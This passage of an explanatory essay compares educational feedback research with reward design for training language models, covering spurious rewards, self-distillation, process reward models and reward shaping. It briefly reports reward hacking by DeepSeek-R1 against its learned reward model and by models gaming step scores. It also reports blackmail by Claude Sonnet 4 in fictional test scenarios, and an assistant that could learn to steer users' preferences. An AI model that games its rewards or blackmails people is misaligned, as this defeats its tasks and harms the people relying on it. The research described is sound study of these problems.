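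Wisniewski and colleagues used different categories. Rewards and punishments, which contain very little information about the task, had an average effect of 0.24 across 39 effects. Corrective feedback, typically a verdict with the right answer, averaged 0.46 across 238 effects. High-information feedback averaged 0.99 across 42 effects. This category adds help with self-regulation, such as monitoring one's own attention or motivation, so the kind of information may explain its high average as much as the amount does. Wisniewski and colleagues coded the studies from abstracts, and these three categories cover only a third of the effects in their analysis.

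Most of these comparisons are between different studies, which may also differ in their pupils and tests. A network meta-analysis makes better use of experiments that compare types of feedback directly, and it links the other experiments through shared control conditions. For example, if explanations beat no feedback by 0.5 in one experiment and verdicts beat it by 0.1 in another, explanations beat verdicts by an indirectly estimated 0.4. Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, combined 163 effects from 77 experiments in this way. Elaborated feedback was the most likely to be best, both for recalling material and for transferring it to new problems, and correctness feedback did worse than the other types.

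*The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning*, a network meta-analysis of 46 studies, compares types of elaborated feedback. Explanations and worked examples helped, but hints had no significant effect. Among learners with little prior knowledge, only explanations had a significant benefit. Beginners may not know how to use a hint, even though it contains more information than a right-or-wrong verdict.

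A recent experiment supports the ranking less clearly. In *Feedback complexities interact with prior knowledge*, Töllner, Kuhl and Besser (2026) randomly assigned 190 German seventh-graders to four groups that practiced adding fractions on tablets. One group got no feedback and another got only verdicts. The other two got verdicts plus an explanation after each mistake, one group of the steps to follow and the other of why those steps work. On a 20-question test, the group without feedback averaged 6.3 correct answers. The others averaged 11.6 with only verdicts, 11.4 with the steps and 12.4 with the reasons, and the differences between these three were not statistically significant.

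The experiment had fewer than the 328 pupils that Töllner and colleagues had calculated they needed, so it was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for explanations. All three feedback groups also saw the correct answer after a second mistake, so even the "verdict" group was told more than whether its answers were right. Explanations of why the steps work may help beginners most. For a pupil who had scored zero on the pretest, the statistical model predicts about 12 correct answers after such explanations, compared with 8.5 after verdicts and 2.5 without feedback.

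Explanations probably work better because they narrow the search for the mistake. Suppose a pupil writes that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖. Marking it wrong rules out only ⅖. Giving her the correct answer, ⅚, helps her only with this sum. Explaining that the pieces must be the same size before she can count them together helps her with every sum of this kind, which would account for the larger advantage of explanations on new problems.

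### The information in a pass or a fail

Alan Turing described a similar limit for machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed educating a machine somewhat like a child, but argued that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the poem *Casabianca* by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. The child would receive many blows before finishing. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have a second, unemotional channel for giving the machine instructions.

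Information theory makes the limit exact. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a test with probability p, each verdict contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity called the binary entropy. At a pass rate of 50% this is exactly 1 bit, the most that a pass/fail reward can contain. At a pass rate of 1% it is

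H(0.01) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

so the developers need about twelve attempts to get as much information as one attempt provides at 50%. A success at this rate is very informative, at 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 verdicts confirm what anyone would have guessed.

Text can carry much more information than a pass/fail verdict. If a program has 100 lines and each is equally likely to contain the fault, an error message that identifies the line provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is about 80 times what a verdict provides on average when 1% of attempts pass. The message also arrives after a failure, which is when the verdict provides the least information.

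The reward only scales or reverses a direction that comes from the model's own answer, so an update can change billions of weights even when the reward carries only one bit of information.

Entropy is also only an upper limit. Suppose a faulty checker ignores the answer and tosses a coin. Its rewards have an entropy of 1 bit but reveal nothing about the answer. The information that a reward R provides about an answer Y is

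I(R; Y) = H(R) − H(R | Y)

where H(R | Y) is the uncertainty about the reward that remains for someone who knows the answer. For a reliable checker this remainder is zero, so all the entropy counts. For the coin it is 1 bit, so I = 1 − 1 = 0. On this reasoning, random rewards should teach a model nothing.

### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with random rewards, and some of the scores went up sharply. Their main subject was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. They trained copies of it with five kinds of reward:

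| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

With the same random rewards, Llama and OLMo models either barely improved or got worse. Even the Qwen model gained much less on problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. On those problems, the four flawed rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

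Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the Qwen model's existing tendency to work through problems in Python code. Before this training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with flawed rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

With code in 65% of answers, those two accuracies average to 49.4%, which is the starting score. If the share rises to 90% and the accuracies stay the same, the score becomes 57.6%. By this rough estimate, writing code more often would explain about 8 of the 21 points. The rest must come from something else, such as more accurate answers with or without code.

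In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the shift toward code under random rewards to clipping, a limit on how far training can move a token's probability before the update stops counting. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 2% reaches it at 2.4% or 1.6%. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so clipping can block decreases in its probability but never increases. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so clipping makes training favor whatever the model was already likely to do, which for this Qwen model was writing code, a habit that happened to help.

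Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, summarizes the evidence. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that flawed rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

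A third view is that training draws out ability a model already has, whatever the reward, and that strong models have more of it. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the clipping effect too small to carry a learning signal and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly changed how varied a model's answers were. In an experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), even the questions were random strings of tokens. Training OLMo, Qwen and Llama models had sharply different results depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the instruction must have drawn on something the models had already learned.

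*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different models, instructions and clipping settings. But under any of the three explanations, a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned from its rewards. *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a second copy of the model with uninformative rewards and comparing the two, much as a drug trial uses a placebo group. This separates the effect of the information in the rewards from the effect of being trained at all.

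### Turning comments into weight changes

Several methods try to get more into the weights than a verdict. Tayal and colleagues arrange them along a spectrum, from training on whole critiques to compressing each judgment into one number. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, uses the model's ability to read feedback to decide which parts of an answer to change. One step goes as follows:

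1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A testing program runs them and returns text, such as an error message with the line number and the input that caused the crash. If one of the answers passed, the training program uses it as a sample solution for the others.
3. The training program adds this text to the question and has the model recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. The model writes nothing new.
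4. For each token, the training program compares the probabilities with and without the feedback.
5. It changes the weights so that the model's predictions without the feedback move closer to its predictions with the feedback.

The model with the feedback in its input acts as a teacher for the same model without it. The comparison in step 4 gives every token its own advantage:

A_t = log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

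Here f is the feedback, y_t is the token and y_<t is the answer up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 60% to 15%, the token's advantage is log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39. A token whose probability stays at 90% has an advantage of 0.

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns lower probabilities mainly to the tokens that make the range include n. Ordinary group-relative training would give every token in the answer the same advantage, so it would penalize the correct parts as much as the mistake.

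Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The model's score rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with ordinary rewards and to 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached 41.2% with a quarter as many generated answers as ordinary rewards needed.

The researchers averaged the token advantages into a single number per answer to test whether the gain came from the extra information or from assigning blame token by token. The model still did better than with ordinary rewards but worse than with full SDPO, so both seem to matter. The kind of text also mattered. In shorter runs, training with error messages alone reached 39.9%, with sample solutions alone 42.6%, and with both 48.3%.

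The same experiments tested in-context feedback before any training. Qwen3-8B's starting score was 27.9%. It solved 32.5% of the problems when it could read the error messages from an earlier attempt, and 42.4% when it could read a successful solution, though in that case it could simply copy the solution.

SDPO's benefit grew with model size. It was slight on the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than ordinary rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family. This resembles the finding that beginners get no significant benefit from hints, since in both cases the learner must be able to use the information.

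### Retests on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues had trained the model on all 131 problems with half of the unit tests for each, and then measured its score on the same problems with all the tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that this does not show whether the model can solve problems it has never seen. They split the problems into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. After 200 steps, the scores on the unseen half had changed as follows:

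| Model | Ordinary rewards (percentage points) | SDPO (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO worked about as well on the training problems as Hübotter and colleagues had reported, and it was ahead of ordinary rewards after 80 steps. With longer training, ordinary rewards overtook it on both Qwen models. With the richer feedback, the models had mostly learned to solve the specific problems they were trained on.

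SDPO had a similar drawback in science. When Adhinarta and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on questions from one science, the model's average accuracy on other subjects fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points. Training with ordinary rewards raised it slightly. *DemoPSD* (2026) also reports that SDPO overfits. Its modified version of the method finished 7.9 points higher on graduate-level science questions.

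A related method shows the model a reference solution to each mathematics problem instead of an error message. Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the solution mattered by replacing it with the solution to a different problem, a control similar to assigning rewards at random. On three sets of competition problems, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% with the matching solution, 65.1% with the mismatched one and 65.3% with none.

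*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tests the teacher more directly, by having models choose how to continue a solution that has gone wrong. Seeing the reference solution raised the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 57.4% to 63.1%. It made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, perhaps because they usually chose well without it.

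The mathematics of the previous section suggests why SDPO can fail. A small step along the gradient of the expected reward cannot lower that reward, but SDPO moves the weights in a different direction, g. The change in expected reward is then approximately

J(θ + ηg) − J(θ) ≈ η ⟨∇J, g⟩

The product ⟨∇J, g⟩ is positive only if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Adhinarta and colleagues estimated the cosine of this angle, using the gradient for unseen programming problems. For Qwen3-8B, the cosine was +0.12 with ordinary rewards and −0.17 with SDPO, so a small SDPO step should make the model slightly worse at new problems. For the other two models, SDPO's cosine was slightly positive. SDPO's richer feedback also made updates far more consistent from one run to the next than ordinary rewards did, but it did not point them toward better answers.

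Another cause may be that the training removes expressions of doubt. A model that has just read the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "perhaps", so a copy trained to match it stops writing them too. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) links this to worse reasoning, because models often reconsider a mistake when they express doubt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) likewise finds that such training can make models that reason at length worse at searching for a solution. Hübotter and colleagues, however, presented SDPO's short answers as an advantage. In one example, the model trained with ordinary rewards wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got a chemistry question wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764.

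*Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO drove the mathematics training score of a base model, which had only learned to predict text, to zero within 20 steps. *STEPS* (2026) describes falling scores and shrinking answers in more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant on long mathematics problems. These experiments all used fairly small open models, so they don't show how SDPO would perform on the largest ones.

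### Matching the comment to the attempt

Kara and Ersoy (2026) made the closest equivalent to the classroom comparison in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback and tested it on problems it had not seen. It solved 19.7% with pass/fail rewards, 30.6% with a reference solution, and 35.8% with a step-by-step critique of its attempt. The three kinds of feedback rank in the same order as in the education research.

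Kara and Ersoy explain why the critique worked better by looking at individual tokens. A reference solution usually differs from the attempt in method and wording, so the comparison lowers the probability of almost every token in the attempt, even when the attempt is correct. The critique repeated the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, so the negative advantages clustered around the mistake.

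The method was surprisingly sensitive to wording. When the critique contained only "This step is correct" instead of a copy of the step, the tokens in that step tended to get negative advantages. A pupil would take the comment as approval, but in training the comment matters only through its effect on the model's predictions. Those predictions stay close to the original attempt only if the critique includes the attempt's words for the model to copy.

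The test had 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the critique's lead over the reference solution amounts to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also used these problems to pick each method's best result during training. In both text conditions, the teacher reasoned at length before answering while the trained model did not. Adhinarta and colleagues found that this difference alone can produce large gains, so it may explain much of the gap between text feedback and pass/fail rewards. It cannot explain the gap between the critique and the reference solution, because the teacher reasoned in both.

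### Explanations in training examples

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, found a large benefit from explanations in a different part of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tested the model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system in a similar situation did nothing wrong, and the rate fell to 15%. When the examples also showed the system reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

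Another model had filtered bad behavior out of both sets of examples, so the difference came from the reasoning and not from stricter selection. A much smaller set of examples from a different kind of situation worked about as well. In these, the AI system faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas.

This experiment tests explanation in instruction, not feedback on attempts. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to imitate written examples, and nobody commented on the model's own mistakes. The classroom equivalent is a worked example with the reasons included, which a teacher can give pupils before they attempt anything.

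Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added the explanations even earlier. They trained a model on documents about the principles behind good behavior before training it on examples of that behavior. In a toy demonstration, they trained two models on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and it went on to favor cheaper options in art and transportation. The other had been trained on documents that attributed them to American values, and it took more pro-American positions on politics. The examples fit both principles, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

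In more realistic tests, the combination of documents and examples reduced harmful behavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the documents: rules alone, rules with reasons, and rules with subrules that matched the reasons in length. Both additions improved behavior. When one of the models learned the rules alone, it misused them to justify harm in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and reasons to 2%, so reasons reduced misuse more than the same amount of extra detail did.

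The education finding partly applies to feedback on a model's attempts. Neither a pupil nor a model can learn from a bare verdict what to change, and a model that reads a more informative comment can do better on its next try. But a pupil who understands an explanation can apply it to the next problem, while a model in training depends on the formula its developers chose for turning the comment into new weights. On unseen problems, models trained with the best-tested formula so far do worse than models trained on a plain pass or fail.

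## Feedback on steps and feedback on results

A teacher who marks every line of a long calculation gives the pupil more information than one who marks only the final answer, because the pupil can see where the work went wrong even without an explanation. Developers can likewise reward a model for its final answer or for each step that led to it.

Hattie and Timperley consider process feedback one of the most powerful kinds, but few of the classic experiments tested it. In their 1996 review, Kluger and DeNisi found only six usable effects for process feedback. The effects in that review had a variance of 0.97, so the average of six effects would have a standard error of about 0.4, which is as large as the average benefit of feedback. Six effects are far too few to show whether comments on the process work better than comments on the result.

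### Paying pupils for inputs or outputs

Economists have run much larger experiments on the related question of whether to pay pupils for what they do (inputs) or for what they achieve (outputs). A payment carries less information than a comment, but it is closer to a model's reward because both are only amounts assigned to a performance.

Economist Roland Fryer's *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011) reports randomized trials in 203 public schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago. The trials involved about 27,000 students, including the control groups, and distributed $9.4 million. An earlier version, Fryer (2010), also covers Washington, DC. The last two columns of the table below show effects on general achievement tests, in standard deviations.

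| City and grade | What earned money | Payment | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | Reading a book and passing a quiz on it | $2 per book | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Washington, 6th to 8th | Attendance, behavior and three measures chosen by the school | Up to $100 every two weeks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| New York, 4th | Scores on ten tests | Up to $25 per test | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| New York, 7th | Scores on ten tests | Up to $50 per test | 0.00 | −0.03 |
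| Chicago, 9th | Course grades | $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C | −0.01 | −0.01 |

In Dallas, New York and Chicago, none of these effects differed significantly from zero, although the trials could not reliably detect effects below 0.15. The reading effect in Washington was borderline significant. In Dallas, pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.17, while those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.12 lower than their control group. The lower score was not statistically significant, but Fryer suspects that reading English books displaced the Spanish these children were learning at school.

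The 2010 version concluded that paying for inputs works and paying for outputs does not. Fryer gives the same advice in a presentation published by The Hamilton Project (2022). The 2011 version is rightly more cautious, because the case for paying for inputs rests on one subgroup in Dallas, an imprecise result in Washington, and comparisons between cities whose pupils differed in age and many other ways.

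Economists normally expect payments for results to work better. A student knows more than a school board about how she learns, and a payment for results lets her choose her own method, while a payment for reading favors one method even if it doesn't suit her. But this assumes that she knows how to produce the result, and Fryer's main explanation is that many students did not.

His evidence comes from researchers who observed twelve New York students, their families and ten classrooms. The students liked the scheme. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they chose almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when the researchers asked how they could earn more next time, students talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. Nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. The payments didn't raise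 scores on the tests that earned money. On the last paid mathematics test, seventh-graders in the program scored 0.115 standard deviations below the control group.

Fryer offers three other explanations. Students may lack the self-control to work now for a reward weeks later, they may need better teaching before effort can improve their results, or they may think test scores depend mostly on luck.

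*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) reports a later experiment that compared rewards for inputs with rewards for outputs in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, India, all using the same mathematics software. Some classes earned rewards for mastering the practice modules, some for their scores on a test at the end of the unit, and some earned no rewards. On a second, unrewarded test, pupils who had been rewarded for the modules scored 0.58 standard deviations above the control group. Those who had been rewarded for test scores were 0.24 standard deviations above it, a difference that was mostly not statistically significant.

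This is much better evidence for paying for inputs than the comparison between American cities. But the module rewards also came sooner and more often. They worked especially well for pupils who had shown a strong preference for immediate rewards before the experiment, so timing probably explains part of the advantage.

Paying for inputs can also do little for results, or even harm them. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) describes a trial in 50 Houston schools. In half of them, fifth-graders earned $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered in a practice program, and their parents and teachers could earn money too. These pupils mastered 1.09 standard deviations more objectives than the control group, but their scores on the state mathematics test rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, and their reading scores fell by the same amount.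 Lower-achieving pupils also mastered many more objectives, but they gained nothing in mathematics and lost 0.17 standard deviations in reading.

### How one reward reaches every step

A student in New York who wanted a higher score had to work out what to do differently, but a model doesn't have to, because training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. However, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so one attempt doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame (the credit assignment problem).

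Training solves this problem slowly, by averaging over many attempts. Suppose half of a model's attempts use a good method that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and half use a poor one that gives it 20% of the time. Half of the answers also contain the word "thus" and the other half contain "so", which doesn't affect the result. The average reward is 0.4, so every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.6 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.4. Averaged over many attempts, the good method has an advantage of +0.2 and the word "thus" has an advantage of zero.

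In a single group of eight attempts, though, luck matters almost as much as the method. If four of the answers contain "thus", the standard deviation of that word's average advantage is about 0.17, close to the method's 0.2. After a hundred such groups it is about 0.02, so the method's 0.2 is easy to distinguish from luck.

Fryer's main explanation therefore has no close counterpart in weight updates. Training can reinforce right answers even if the model has no method for producing them, as long as it sometimes does. It also doesn't depend on resisting a distraction today to earn a reward next month. Fryer's point about luck does carry over, because a noisy result is poor evidence about any one step. A training program can compensate with thousands of attempts, while the New York students had ten tests in a year.

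### Scoring the steps

Developers can also reward the steps themselves. A process reward model is a model that gives each step of an answer a score. In the usual formula, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the total reward for an answer with T steps is the sum of these scores:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

To train such a model, developers need examples of good and bad steps. The first large collections came from people who read solutions and marked the mistakes, which is slow and expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, in which a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step and developers count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations from the end of step 3 succeed but only one of eight from the end of step 4 does, step 4 probably contains a mistake. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses labels from Lean, a formal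 proof checker, to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language.

A person usually labels a step by whether it is correct, while counting how many continuations reach the right answer measures how promising the step is. In a geometry problem, noting that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees is correct but may not help at all. An arithmetic error does little harm to the chance of success if the model usually corrects it later.

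### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often people checking the reasoning found a mistake.

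| Training method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final results | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In every case, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. A program then picked one, by majority vote in the first two rows and with the reward model in the others.

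Training a model with rewards for correct final answers worked about as well as training it on human solutions, as measured by how often its answers were right, and took much less human labor. But it led to more faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day," then correctly answered 12.

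The figures for faulty reasoning are rough. They come from 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both human raters had to spot the mistake, or 31.7% if one was enough. Imitating a written solution is instruction rather than feedback on an attempt, so the first two rows don't isolate the effect of judging steps.

The last two rows come closer, and they show almost no difference. The reward model trained only on final results had largely learned to check steps. Its judgments agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to right answers. The comparison was also uneven, because they had only 1,560 solutions with human step labels and started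 the step-trained model from the weights of the result-trained one.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems and far more labels. People judged 800,000 individual steps. The researchers got significantly better results from step labels than from final-answer labels, and their best system solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a set of competition problems.

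But *Let's Verify Step by Step* did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model used its step scores only to choose among finished solutions. The experiment therefore shows that step labels produce a better reward model, but not that rewarding steps produces a better problem solver. Training is a harder test because it pushes the problem solver toward whatever the reward model overrates.

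### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this difficulty when it developed its reasoning model R1. It tried process reward models early in the project and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, lists the reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
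- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model earns high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, and developers then have to keep retraining the judge.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model that preceded R1, with programmed checks of the final answer and its format. For R1, it used a learned reward model for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 came to exploit this reward model and performed worse on tasks that needed complex reasoning.

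The third reason may explain why the earlier experiments looked more favorable. Choosing the best of 96 solutions gives a model limited opportunity to exploit a judge's weaknesses, whereas large-scale reinforcement learning gives it many more chances. DeepSeek's report describes one company's early attempt, and other developers may have decided differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) infers from OpenAI's published research that the company uses process reward models as well as outcome rewards, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its reasoning models.

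### Step scores since DeepSeek-R1

Learned judges also did poorly on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

Judges have improved since then, partly because researchers found a way to train them without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction. Because checking the steps carefully helps with the prediction, training improves the checking too.

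A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained with about 3,200 labeled solutions, scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. It beat the other trained process reward models in the comparison, as well as Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4 Instruct working from instructions alone. This supports Uesato and colleagues' 2022 observation that a judge can learn about steps from results. But like Lightman and colleagues' experiment, this test measures how good the judge is, not how good a model trained with its scores would be.

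Other researchers replace the judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models are opaque and open to gaming, which brings back problems that automatic checks had removed from the grading of final answers. Its method checks each operation against a declared description of its expected inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need a model to estimate whether the step is right. The method only works for tasks whose steps have such a formal description, which rules out writing a letter or a legal argument.

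One compromise is to keep the final check and add step scores to it. *VeriGate* (2026) does this for group-relative training. It assumes that step scores are useful and examines how to include them without losing the reliability of the final check.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They also give a safety argument for judging actions individually. If developers train an assistant to maximize users' overall satisfaction, it may learn to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead judges each action on its own merits, a later change in users' preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it. This works only if the person understands the action, which may be harder than measuring the result when the work is complicated.

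### Rewards for progress

Even accurate step scores can teach the wrong behavior if the learner can earn them repeatedly. Suppose a robot stands 5 meters from a door. It earns 1 point for every meter it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 5 more points when it reaches the door, which ends the exercise. Going straight to the door earns 10 points. But if the robot keeps stepping a meter forward and a meter back, it has 11 points after 22 moves and can keep earning more. Training for the highest score will teach it to step back and forth near its starting point.

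The solution is to charge as much for retreating as for approaching. Potential-based reward shaping does this in a general way. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the situation is. A move from s to s′ then earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let the potential be minus the distance to the door, and let γ be 1. A meter forward now earns +1 and a meter back earns −1, so a circle earns nothing. Over a route of T moves, all the potentials in between cancel:

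Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. In the example, every route to the door earns a bonus of 5, however long or winding it is. The bonus can't change which route is best, but it tells the robot much earlier whether it is going the right way.

For a mathematics problem, the potential can be the estimated chance that the solution will end in the right answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) mentions several methods that reward progress in this sense. Take a problem that a model solves in a quarter of its attempts, and a four-step attempt that fails:

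| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | 50% | +0.25 |
| 2. Restates the equation | 50% | 0 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | 12.5% | −0.375 |
| 4. Gives a wrong answer | 0% | −0.125 |

The four rewards add up to −0.25, which is the advantage that group-relative training would give every token of this answer. Rewarding progress instead credits the good first step and assigns most of the penalty to the step that lost the minus sign.

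Adding up the scores themselves, as in the textbook formula, rewards the model for padding its solutions. If each step scores 0.9, a three-step solution earns 2.7 and a ten-step solution earns 9. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can lead to needlessly long reasoning unless developers add some overall constraint. If the rewards are for progress instead, a step that doesn't change the chance of success earns nothing.

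Shaping still requires a good judge. Suppose a false step, stated confidently, raises the judge's estimate from 50% to 90%, and the final check lowers it to 0. The sum of the rewards is still right because the later loss cancels the undeserved gain. But if the training program credits each step only with its own change, it will reinforce the false step. To keep the guarantee, it must also count the rewards that come after each step, which brings back some of the noise that step scores were meant to remove.

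### Progress feedback in people

People also seem to benefit from hearing about their progress. For example, a teacher might tell a pupil that she spelled 14 words correctly this week, up from 11 last week. In Kluger and DeNisi's review, feedback about change since earlier trials had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.28 for other feedback. Like the review's other comparisons, this one is between different studies.

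The likely cause is motivation. A pupil who sees that she is improving has reason to think her effort is helping and to keep going, even if 14 words out of 20 is still a poor mark. A weight update has no such effect, because a model in training can't become discouraged and stop.

To reward a model for improving on last week's score, a developer would subtract the old score from each new reward. Like subtracting the group's average, this doesn't change the expected direction of the update, so on average the model would learn the same thing as it would from the original rewards. Rewards for progress work in training because they compare one step with the next within a single attempt, which helps to locate the mistake. Comparing a pupil's work with last week's encourages her but doesn't show her where she went wrong.

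News of progress could help a model that reads it. A coding agent that learns its latest change raised the number of passed tests from six to eight has good evidence for keeping the change. That benefit would come from the information, not from encouragement, so we can't use the 0.55 to estimate its size.

The Houston finding has the clearest counterpart in AI training. Pupils mastered many more of the objectives they were paid for but learned little more mathematics, because mastering objectives was only loosely connected with learning. Training a model on step scores creates the same incentive to produce steps that score well, whether or not they help reach a correct answer. Developers who have a reliable check on the final answer should therefore keep it and use step scores mainly to divide credit among the steps.

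## When feedback comes, how often, and what remains when it stops

A pupil whose teacher corrects every line may do well in class and badly in the exam, where nobody corrects anything. Researchers have to test her after the feedback stops to find out whether it taught her anything. Developers face a similar problem when they train a model with comments that its users won't provide.

### Performance and learning

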